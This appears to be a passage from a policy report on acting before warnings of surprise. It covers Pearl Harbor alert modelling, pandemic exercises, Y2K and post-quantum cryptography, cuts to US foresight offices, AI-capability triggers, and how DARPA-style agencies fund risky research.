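Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that putting the forces in Hawaii on alert would have been 1/100,000 as bad as an unexpected attack. By the rule above, an alert would have made sense if the chance of an attack was even slightly more than one in 100,000. They chose the ratio themselves because they found no discussion of it from 1941. The ratio is probably too low for repeated use, since a fleet on alert almost every week could not train properly, and its crews would soon stop believing the alerts.

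In 1973, a false alarm made it harder for Israel to act on a later warning that was correct. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May than they did in October, when it came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wrongly expected an attack in May. Handel told Betts that Elazar then lost credibility with intelligence officers and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

An official who always denies the danger will usually be right. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 and rejected every prediction of war. He was wrong about both world wars, but he said those were his only errors, which gave him a success rate of about 96 per cent.

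### The pandemic that officials had rehearsed

The US government had many warnings of a pandemic before 2020. In 2008, for example, the National Intelligence Council's long-range forecast *Global Trends 2025* described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that might emerge by 2025, perhaps in China or South-East Asia.

In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed for a pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. According to slides from the City of Chicago (2019), the series began in January with a two-day discussion inside HHS and ended in August with a four-day exercise in which local, state, federal and private organisations had to respond to a new strain of bird flu that spread between people.

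*Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Pulse Uganda, describes the scenario. Air travellers carried the virus out of China, and doctors first detected it in the United States in Chicago. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic 47 days later, too late to prevent an expected 110 million American illnesses and 586,000 deaths. During the exercise, federal agencies competed over who was in charge, and hospitals and state officials struggled to find out what equipment was available. COVID-19 later killed more than 1.1 million Americans.

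The final HHS *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month in which the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. Its key findings begin with legal authorities, funding and planning, which are matters for officials and Congress. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the government had done little about many of the lessons.

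The timing of the exercise makes this criticism a little unfair, because nobody could have rebuilt the country's supply of medical equipment in the five months after August. But officials had much longer to fix some of the problems. The national stockpile distributed tens of millions of protective masks during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and successive governments did not replace most of them. Public spending on research did help produce vaccines, but they came too late to help hospitals in the first months.

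The United States also looked better prepared on paper than in the exercise. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international comparison by researchers, ranked it first for pandemic preparedness. Britain had plans too, but its official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. The warning about "a respiratory pandemic" was broad enough to cover COVID-19, but officials planned for one familiar kind.

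### Two warnings that governments acted on

The year-2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. Unless fixed, many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900 and made errors in anything that depended on dates, such as pensions or maintenance schedules. The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s with little effect. Governments acted mostly in the second half of the 1990s, when the date was close.

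In February 1998 President Bill Clinton put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of a White House council on the Year 2000 computer problem. Federal agencies had until March 1999 to repair their most important systems, and a congressional subcommittee published grades for their progress. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money and passed a law that gave companies some protection from lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs. Agencies had fixed about 92 per cent of these systems by the March deadline, and they finished nearly all the others by the end of the year.

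The failures in January 2000 were mostly small. In one of the more serious ones, a ground system could not process data from American spy satellites for several hours. Countries such as Italy and Russia had started late, spent much less and also escaped disaster, so some people concluded that governments had wasted their money. This is fair evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. But late starters could use repairs that software companies had already made for other customers, and many of them depended less on computers. Programmers also found and corrected many faults, which shows that the problem was real.

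With quantum computers, nobody knows the date. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the most widely used methods of exchanging secret keys and signing messages. No such machine existed, but a spy could copy encrypted messages and keep them until one did. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and the quantum computer arrives in *z* years, then some secrets will be exposed if

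*x* + *y* > *z*.

If secrets must last 15 years and the replacement takes 10, work has to start at least 25 years before the machine arrives. A government can use this calculation to decide to start now, even if its estimate of when the machine will arrive is very rough.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and breaks other people's, announced in 2015 that it planned to move to new cryptographic methods. NIST opened a public competition the next year and received 82 proposals, which cryptographers around the world tried to break. In 2022, two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after it had survived years of scrutiny. NIST published its first three final standards in August 2024 and chose another method in 2025, partly as a backup in case one of the others fails.

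Governments set the deadlines. A 2022 US presidential memorandum set the goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In 2025 Britain's NCSC told large organisations to find out by 2028 where they use vulnerable encryption, replace it in their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The NSA's first big deadline is weeks away. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must generally support the new methods.

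Web browsers have moved fastest, because a few companies can update them for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used quantum-resistant key exchange. Replacing digital signatures and the encryption in old industrial equipment is slower. Work on the quantum threat has started successfully, but it is still uncertain whether organisations will finish on time.

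| | Year 2000 | Quantum-resistant encryption | Pandemic before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Fixed by the calendar | Unknown, but governments chose 2035 | None |
| Named fix | Correct the dates or replace the system | Published NIST standards | Several, depending on the disease |
| Owner | White House council and agency heads | NIST for standards, each organisation for its own systems | Disputed between agencies |
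| Budget | $3.35 billion in emergency money | US estimate of $7.1 billion for 2025–2035 | Funding among the exercise's main problems |

The quantum case suggests that a government can set a useful date even when a threat does not come with one. Its budget is the weakest part, because the $7.1 billion is an estimate, not available funding. Two successes are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, and both problems were unusually suited to engineers. Unlike a faulty date, attackers with AI adapt to a fix, so one that works against them this year may soon need replacing.

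### The American foresight offices

Since 2025 the US government has closed or shrunk several offices that were supposed to look furthest ahead. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the *Global Trends* forecasts every four years. Her office, ODNI, coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the same reorganisation would leave ODNI with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February 2025.

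ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the official reason, which is that the group had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the next *Global Trends* and found that it broke professional standards of analysis and conflicted with the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet gives no examples from the draft. Poor analysis would be a good reason for reform if the charge were true, but conflict with the president's priorities is a weak one, because a forecast is most useful when it covers something leaders had not planned for.

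ODNI also scaled back its centres for cyber threats and biosecurity, which cover two of the main kinds of AI-enabled attack. It said other parts of government already did the same work. Some duplication is wasteful, but Schelling's warning about jobs that everyone leaves to somebody else applies here too.

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied threats 20 to 30 years ahead since 1973. He reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, but also asked for a plan to rebuild it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley had questioned whether the office was doing its job and accused it of wasting money. An article from the think tank CNAS (2025) defended the office, crediting it with recognising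 China's military ambitions decades before most of the Pentagon did. The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. Hegseth restored it in October 2025 with less money and a lower rank.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, with the deputy secretary of defence among its members. The committee must study AI systems more advanced than any that exist and advise on how to adopt them, control their risks and defend against an enemy's use of them. Its report to Congress, due by 31 January 2027, will give outsiders their first good chance to judge its work. Its senior membership may help a warning reach somebody who can act, but the committee cannot replace an office that watches for threats over decades, because the law ends it after 2027.

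### Deciding before the warning comes

Governments can reduce delay by agreeing in advance what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, for example, each type of alert triggers a response that planners have already prepared, and the analyst has to know how long that response takes. The model assumes two days to get the forces in Hawaii ready and seven days for Singapore, so a warning about Singapore has to come earlier.

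The same reasoning could apply to AI. Let *H* be the time horizon at which models become dangerous to some service, *L* the months needed to prepare, and *d* the doubling time. Preparation must then begin when the time horizon reaches

*H* × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

Suppose officials want hospitals to replace their oldest systems before AI models can complete 40-hour hacking tasks, and the work takes a year. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, hospitals must start when models can complete tasks of about seven hours. Under AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, officials would have set the trigger for starting work at about 14 hours. If models then improved at the faster rate, they would go from 14 hours to 40 in seven months, and the hospitals would finish five months late. A trigger should therefore allow for faster progress than the best current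 estimate. The measurement must also keep working as models improve, which is already a problem for AISI's time horizon.

Triggers have worked in public health, though they can lead governments to buy more than they need. Before 2009, several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect if WHO declared an influenza pandemic. WHO declared one in June 2009, so the governments did not have to negotiate during the emergency. But the disease was mild for most people. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated less than a tenth of its population, and critics across Europe accused governments of wasting money.

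Following Collingridge's advice, governments could start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as checking stocks or putting staff on call, and require stronger evidence for those that are harder to reverse. A minister can still cancel an agreed response when the trigger is reached, but then has to defend that decision, whereas an ordinary warning can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it.

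### Can AI give better warnings?

AI looks well suited to the problem Wohlstetter described, because it can read far more reports than any team of analysts and compare each one with all the others. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (*International Security*, 2025), Brenner argues that AI will help with planning and short-term forecasts, perhaps giving governments hours or days more notice, but will not eliminate strategic surprise.

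Part of his case is that good data are hard to get, because closed countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, laws and secrecy rules keep some information apart, and enemies can use AI to produce convincing false reports. A system trained on the past may also repeat the CIA's mistake over Cuba and assume that a government will not do what it has never done before. But human analysts made that mistake, so this objection is a weaker argument for relying on people than it looks. Officials could also ask an AI system to look for ways an enemy might break with precedent, for much less than a team would cost.

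Brenner's other objections would hold even with perfect data. Governments react to each other's moves, so a prediction can prompt actions that stop it from coming true, as Marx's may have done. Rival AI systems may also give leaders conflicting advice. A leader who is already certain can ignore a machine's warning as easily as an analyst's. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was sure that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to.

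These arguments show that AI will not make warnings certain, but it could still produce them earlier and with less work. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of the Pacific in 1941 requires 1,104 probability estimates for every 12-hour period. No analyst could have made these by hand, but a computer can make them almost instantly. The model also requires someone to judge how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack. The American commanders of 1941 left no record of having made that judgment, and an AI system could only have guessed what balance of risks they would accept.

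## How do state research agencies fund technology whose use cannot be foreseen, and does it pay?

The American commanders of 1941 had particular warnings to weigh, but a government can also prepare without any warning, by paying scientists to try many risky ideas and keeping the few that work. State research agencies exist to do this, usually by funding universities and companies instead of running their own laboratories. The best known is DARPA, the Pentagon agency that helped develop stealth aircraft, and several governments have copied it. Some of what DARPA funded has changed daily life around the world, but it is much harder to show that these agencies' successes justify the cost of everything else they have funded.

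### How DARPA works

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed Americans who had assumed their country was ahead. Partly in response, the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) the next year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), officials also saw a need to fund promising ideas that would take longer to develop. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA.

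DARPA describes its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise". The two aims go together, because trying to build a weapon is one way to find out what a rival could build. In a passage that the National Academies quote, the historian Michael Handel advises governments to assume the enemy knows as much as they do, and to stay a step ahead. But a rival can copy what DARPA invents, so the agency's inventions may later threaten the United States.

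DARPA has about 100 programme managers, who come from universities, companies and the armed forces and usually stay for three to five years. A manager thinks of a programme, persuades senior officials to pay for it and picks the teams to do the work. Outside experts may comment on the proposals, but the manager does not have to fund the ones with the best average score. This helps unusual ideas get funded, because experts often disagree about them. Managers can also begin with a small project, called a seedling, to move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

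Managers who serve short terms have a reason to hurry and little career reason to protect an old project. But a manager may leave before the results come in, and the next one may have different priorities.

Managers also have to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for judging proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. In short, they are:

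1. What do you want to achieve, in plain language?
2. How do people do this now, and where do current methods fall short?
3. What is new about your idea, and why might it work?
4. Who would care if it worked, and what would change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The fourth question can be hard to answer for technology whose use nobody can foresee. Bell Labs' patent lawyers, for example, could not have given a good answer about the laser. But a manager needs only one plausible use, even if a different one turns out to matter. ARPA paid for its computer network, the ARPANET, largely so that researchers could share expensive computers. Within a few years most of the traffic was email, which had not been part of the plan.

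The eighth question makes it easier to stop funding work that is failing. DARPA divides programmes into phases, each with a target that the teams know in advance. A team that misses its target may lose its funding, which the manager can give to a team that is doing better.

### Why a portfolio needs little foresight

Suppose an agency funds 20 projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, and that the success of one does not depend on the others. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

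1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Nobody in the agency needs to know which project will succeed. Each will probably fail, so an official who had to defend them one at a time would struggle to defend any. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the agency would need 59 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Cancelling projects early improves the odds further. If each project costs $50 million, $1 billion pays for 20. If the agency instead spends $10 million on the first stage of each project and then cancels three-quarters of them, the same $1 billion pays for 50 first stages and for finishing 12 or 13 projects. If managers mistakenly cancel one in five of the projects that would have worked, each project's chance of success falls from 5 to 4 per cent. Even so, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

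These calculations leave out a lot. The 5 per cent chance of success is a guess at the kind of probability that Knight said nobody could measure. If the true figure is 2 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 projects succeeds is only 33 per cent.

Projects may also fail together. Suppose that all 20 need computers to become much faster, and that there is a 50 per cent chance this will happen in time. Each project has a 10 per cent chance of success if it does and none if it does not, so each project's overall chance is still 5 per cent. But the chance of at least one success is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44 per cent. An agency that puts all its money into one fashionable approach therefore has fewer independent chances of success than it has projects.

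The sums also don't show what a success is worth. One success might be worth more than all the failures cost, as the internet probably was, or it might be a better battery that nobody buys. Unless the research itself does harm, an agency can lose only what it spends on a failed project, while its possible gain has no such limit. Taleb worried about extreme events that do harm, but extreme events can also bring large gains. A government that fears an engineered virus, however, gets little protection from "at least one success" if the successful project was about aircraft. So somebody still has to recognise the class of threat, even if they leave the solution open.

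### What DARPA foresaw about AI

ARPA began funding AI in the early 1960s, when hardly any company would. In 1962 it hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, to run its computing research. He favoured large grants to a few talented groups, with little control over what they did. In 1963 the agency gave MIT about $2 million for a project to let many people use one computer at once. The grant also supported Marvin Minsky's AI group. ARPA also funded work at Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

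Licklider mostly expected people and computers to work together. His 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He guessed that this left about 15 years for people to work in partnership with computers, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Some of the researchers he funded were much more confident. Herbert Simon of Carnegie wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

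The money became harder to get in the 1970s. In 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Heilmeier pressed AI researchers to answer his questions, and many had no convincing answers. DARPA spent about $3 million a year from 1971 to 1976 on programs that could understand speech. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, met the target by recognising about 1,000 words. But it needed a very restricted grammar, and the agency did not fund the follow-up that researchers wanted. Decades later, most commercial speech recognition was based on statistical methods that one of the project's students had developed at Carnegie Mellon. The agency may therefore have stopped the work too early by applying its own rules strictly.

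DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme of its own. The Strategic Computing Initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years and was supposed to produce a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes a plan in which faster chips, new kinds of computer and cleverer software would all advance together. Like the 20 projects that all depend on one assumption, the plan relied on that joint progress. It did not happen, and the programme never produced the promised machine intelligence.

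It still produced useful technology. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, to steer a van by showing it how a person drove. DARPA also supported a planning program called DART, which the military used to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA said that DART alone had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years, but it had an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

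DARPA tried a contest in 2004, offering $1 million to any team whose driverless car could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best car travelled just over seven miles before it got stuck. The agency doubled the prize and ran the race again 18 months later over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, later started Google's driverless car project. DARPA has since held a contest for repairing software, the AI Cyber Challenge.

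Congress had wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to be able to operate without a crew by 2015. The Army fell far short of that goal, while driverless taxis eventually appeared in several American cities. The contest succeeded in finding good engineers and getting them interested in a problem, but the plan behind it was wrong about when and where the technology would be useful.

The method behind today's frontier models came largely from elsewhere. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, write that as late as 2006 researchers found it very hard to train neural networks with more than two hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Six years later a University of Toronto group used chips designed for video games to train an eight-layer network that recognised images much better than earlier programs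 did. The group wrote that it could probably improve the results simply by waiting for faster chips and more data. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that receives public money, had supported the group's leader, Geoffrey Hinton, since 2004, when few others took much interest in neural networks.

DARPA foresaw that thinking machines would matter to the military, but not which method would work or when. Even so, it paid to train many of the people and build much of the computing that later work depended on.

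DARPA's support for mRNA vaccines looks more like foresight. In 2013 it awarded Moderna, then a small company, up to $25 million to work on mRNA drugs that doctors could use quickly against a new disease. Officials did not know which disease would come, but they had recognised the class of threat. Other funders mattered too, since researchers with money from the US National Institutes of Health made a crucial discovery in 2005.

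### The copies

DARPA's reputation has led governments to try the method in other fields. Budgets differ greatly:

| Agency | Began work | Field | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA (US) | 1958 | Defence | $4.322 billion in 2026 |
| IARPA (US) | 2007 | Intelligence | Secret |
| ARPA-E (US) | 2009 | Energy | $460 million in 2025 |
| SPRIND (Germany) | 2019 | Any | €401 million invested, as reported at the end of 2025 |
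| ARPA-H (US) | 2022 | Health | $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| ARIA (UK) | 2023 | Any | £220 million in 2026–27 |

The US president has requested $5.039 billion for DARPA in 2027. Even so, these agencies get a small share of public research money. DARPA receives about 2 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development money. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, has budgeted 42 times as much for UKRI, the country's main research funder, as for ARIA.

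IARPA paid for the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. ARPA-E funds energy technology that is too risky for companies. Eric Lander, President Joe Biden's science adviser, proposed ARPA-H in 2021 and wanted it to copy DARPA's limited terms and its freedom to start or stop projects at short notice, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. ARPA-H (2024) adds two questions to Heilmeier's list, one about access for all patients and one about how people might misperceive or misuse the programme. The second would be useful for any agency that funds biology or AI, since the same result may help both attackers and defenders.

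DARPA has an advantage over most of the agencies modelled on it because it has a very large customer in the same department. If a new radar works, the Air Force can buy it. ARPA-E has to hope that electricity companies will be interested, and ARIA and SPRIND have no natural buyer.

Britain gave ARIA unusual freedom. Its founding law directs it to tolerate failure, and it is exempt from freedom of information requests. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records 86 staff, 15 programmes and more than £500 million committed. It supports more than 200 research teams, in fields from brain implants to Arctic observation. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive since February 2026, used to run an office at DARPA, where she also started a programme to develop software that hackers cannot break into. DSIT (2025) plans to raise ARIA's budget to £400 million by 2029–30. The first programmes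 are only about two years old, so it is too early to judge the results.

Germany has published more about what happens to its projects. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament, reports that SPRIND had funded 314 projects by the end of April 2026. SPRIND did not fund 172 of them (55 per cent) further because it decided that they could not achieve the breakthrough it had hoped for. It cut off funding to only three for missing milestones or failing to meet their contracts, and all three continued without SPRIND's money.

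One would expect a high failure rate from an agency that takes risks, and a much lower one would suggest that SPRIND was choosing safe projects. In a survey of 235 teams, 162 replied, and half of these had earned some revenue. The teams had also raised about €2.80 of private money for each euro of public money. These figures are harder to interpret than the failure rate because successful teams may be more likely to reply, and some might have found investors without SPRIND.

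The government declined to calculate a return on investment, arguing that standard financial methods mainly capture short-term effects and would undervalue breakthroughs that take many years. This is reasonable for an agency that was less than seven years old, but a bad agency could make the same argument. Contracts signed since the start of 2026 require teams to keep reporting after their funding ends, which should make a fairer judgement possible later.

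### What researchers have measured

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) considered which problems suit the DARPA method. They describe technologies as following an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, when money seems to achieve little, then speeds up and finally levels off. They think the method works best near the bottom of a new curve, when there is a clear mission and companies and scientists are failing to take up good ideas. It suits research driven purely by curiosity less well, because a scientist who wants to understand how cells divide may have no milestones to offer. A mature technology does not need it, because companies will usually pay for the next improvement.

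Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Nature Energy*, studied one of the copies, ARPA-E, by following 25 young companies it had funded in 2010. The companies patented more than similar clean energy companies did, but were no more likely to survive, raise private investment or be acquired. ARPA-E seems to have helped the companies invent much more than it helped them sell, as one might expect of an agency without a large customer. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

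The best evidence on how precisely officials should specify the technology they fund comes from *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), a study of US Air Force grants to small firms. Officials had traditionally chosen narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 they also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

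The researchers compared firms that scored just above the line for an award with firms that scored just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because winners probably had better ideas to begin with. Firms close to the line should be much alike, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the award. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, so no firm could easily arrange to score above the line. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before.

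| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No gain |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No gain |
| Another grant from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract by more than two-thirds of the average chance. Conventional awards mainly helped firms win more conventional awards. Anduril, now a major maker of military drones, got its first government contract through an open competition in 2019.

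Open competitions attracted younger firms, many from places like Silicon Valley, but this does not fully explain the result. Firms that had earlier applied for conventional grants also did better with open ones. Conventional topics produced more patents when officials wrote them more broadly. Howell and colleagues think firms told the Air Force about technologies it had not known it could use, as Hayek would have expected.

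The study is a limited guide to research whose practical use may be a decade or more away. It followed firms only until early 2023, and many had adapted something they were already developing for private customers. Contracts and patents also do not show that anyone is safer. DARPA's approach falls between the two types of grant, since its managers choose the problem and let the teams choose how to solve it. The results support describing the problem broadly, but they do not show that a government should have no priorities.

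An older dispute shows that estimates of the payoff from research depend heavily on how far back researchers look. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapons systems and traced about 700 research results that had contributed to them. It classed 91 per cent of the results as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent came from science with no practical aim, so a Pentagon official could have concluded that basic research was a waste of money.

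In 1968 a study called TRACES, commissioned by the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, reached nearly the opposite result from Project Hindsight. It identified about 340 events behind five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. About 70 per cent of these events were research with no particular application in mind, much of it done 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Project Hindsight had mostly looked back only as far as 1945, so it left out older science that engineers by then took for granted.

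Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Both started from successes and worked backwards, so neither could show how much research of either kind had produced nothing useful. TRACES does give a good reason not to judge long-term research after only ten years, but its five cases are far too few to show how much money such research should get.

Economists have since tried to measure the effect of all public research, including the failures. Enrico Moretti and colleagues, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), used changes in defence spending across rich countries to estimate this effect. When governments raised research funding in an industry by 10 per cent, companies in that industry raised their own by about 5 or 6 per cent. This counts against the fear that public money merely replaces private money. Productivity also grew faster.

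*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) reaches a different conclusion about defence. It used decisions by Congress since the Second World War and found that civilian research earned returns of well over 100 per cent, but that military research did little for the productivity of American business. The two studies cover different countries and periods and use different methods, so the question remains open. DSIT estimates that each pound of public money spent on research in Britain brings £8 of net benefit in the long run, but this is an average across all fields, and it comes from a ministry that spends the money.

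These figures don't measure security. Stealth aircraft added little to the productivity of ordinary businesses but were a great success for the Air Force. If DARPA prevented a surprise in the 1980s by trying out an idea before the Soviet Union did, economic statistics would not reflect that benefit.

### Who deserves the credit?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known case for public agencies in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She pointed out that the technologies that make an iPhone "smart", including the internet, satellite navigation and the voice assistant Siri, all depended on public money. Siri grew out of a DARPA programme to build an office assistant for the military. In her view, the state not only corrected market failures but also took risks that private investors avoided and created new markets. She argued that taxpayers should therefore share the profits.

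Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, and Alberto Mingardi, a political theorist, replied to Mazzucato in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that a defence official who funds a network that people later use for shopping is not acting as an entrepreneur, because an entrepreneur tries to discover what customers want and loses money by guessing wrong. They also criticise her for neglecting what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money and how much private work it took to turn public research into products.

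Paying for an early step does not show that the state foresaw the last one, and the history of AI supports this. But it does not follow that the public money was unnecessary. Few companies would have paid for Licklider's groups in 1963, and even Bell Labs nearly overlooked its own laser. For a government worried about future attacks, whether the research would have happened without public money matters more than whether anyone deserves to be called an entrepreneur.

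Lists of successes cannot show whether this funding pays off, because they leave out the failures. An agency that funded 100 projects and one that funded 5,000 could each name ten famous inventions, though the second may have wasted most of its budget. DARPA's website lists the internet, stealth and mRNA vaccines and adds that its results "speak for themselves". It does not mention the hafnium bomb, an idea for a small but immensely powerful weapon that DARPA supported in the early 2000s even though other physicists could not reproduce the experiment behind it.

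Such lists of successes also leave out harm. In the 1960s ARPA helped test herbicide spraying in Vietnam, which led to the use of Agent Orange. Several funders may also claim the same success. For example, the Navy and the Air Force did most of the early work on satellite navigation, while DARPA helped shrink the receivers.

Howell and colleagues avoided these problems by including the firms that just missed an award. Nobody has done the same for DARPA as a whole, and it would be difficult, because a few enormous successes may account for most of its value. An agency could at least publish a full list of what it funded and why each project ended, which SPRIND has come closer to doing than most.

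### What is left for public agencies when companies pay for AI

In the 1960s the US government paid for about two-thirds of all American research and development. It now pays for about a fifth, and companies pay for most of the rest. The change is greatest in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, over 80 times DARPA's budget, and much of it went to data centres for AI. The gap in research spending is smaller than this, since data centres mostly serve customers, but no state research agency could afford to train a series of frontier models.

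Pruet and colleagues write that the largest AI models have used more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest of 2010. They think governments will depend on AI companies for technical information, as they once depended on nuclear scientists to understand deterrence. The parallel is imperfect because many of those scientists worked for governments, which could order them to write a report.

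Frontier models no longer suit a DARPA programme by Azoulay and colleagues' test, because their performance is improving quickly and investors are eager to fund them. Public money can achieve more by funding work that would be valuable but that nobody expects to profit from, such as protecting old hospital equipment whose maker has gone out of business. It can also support methods that most companies ignore, as CIFAR did with neural networks.

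The National Academies warn that the US Army has moved from developing technology towards buying it, although many military inventions have only one possible customer, so companies have little reason to invest before the Army promises to buy. The great industrial laboratories will not do this research instead. Bell Labs could plan decades ahead because its parent company had a monopoly on telephone calls, and none of the laboratories that created the digital age survives in its original form. The committee adds that missing an innovation is more likely to harm national security than backing one that fails.

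Fisher's DARPA programme is a good example of work a public agency can do early. From 2012 its researchers wrote control software for drones and proved mathematically that important parts of it behaved as intended. They let professional hackers into one of the computers on an unmanned helicopter, and the hackers could not get from there to the flight controls. Few customers would have paid for such expensive software at the time. Such software is more attractive now that AI can find ordinary flaws cheaply.

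AI advances so quickly that even this kind of work is hard to plan. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 1,200 times during a four-year programme. ARIA has already had to change parts of its Safeguarded AI programme and double its investment in cheaper AI computing. An agency that can drop its plans has an advantage over one that must follow a five-year budget, but a team that changes direction every few months may never finish a ten-year project.

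The Pentagon's latest plans favour research that will produce results sooner. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $343.7 billion for research, development and testing in 2027, 63 per cent more than in 2026. Funding for basic research would fall by 11 per cent to $2.14 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of the total. The Army had three budget lines for AI research, worth $68 million in 2026, and requests nothing for them in 2027. Its line for advanced technology against small drones would grow from $8 million to $157 million. The Army may have moved some of the AI work to other lines, and companies are doing far more of it than the Army ever did. Companies are less likely to make up for cuts to basic research that will have no customer for ten years.

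## Can AI repair software faster than attackers can exploit it?

Companies also tend to neglect widely used software that none of them owns. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, but sometimes only a handful of people maintain a program. In 2023 DARPA set out to show that AI could find and repair flaws in such programs before attackers used them. The effort has largely succeeded, since AI can now write many repairs in under an hour. But organisations often take weeks to install a repair, and attackers can still use the flaw in the meantime.

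### DARPA's contest for repairing software

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* explains that the agency joined in 2024 and committed $20 million, partly because cyber attacks had forced hospitals to send patients elsewhere. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and the teams' systems worked on these copies for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models.

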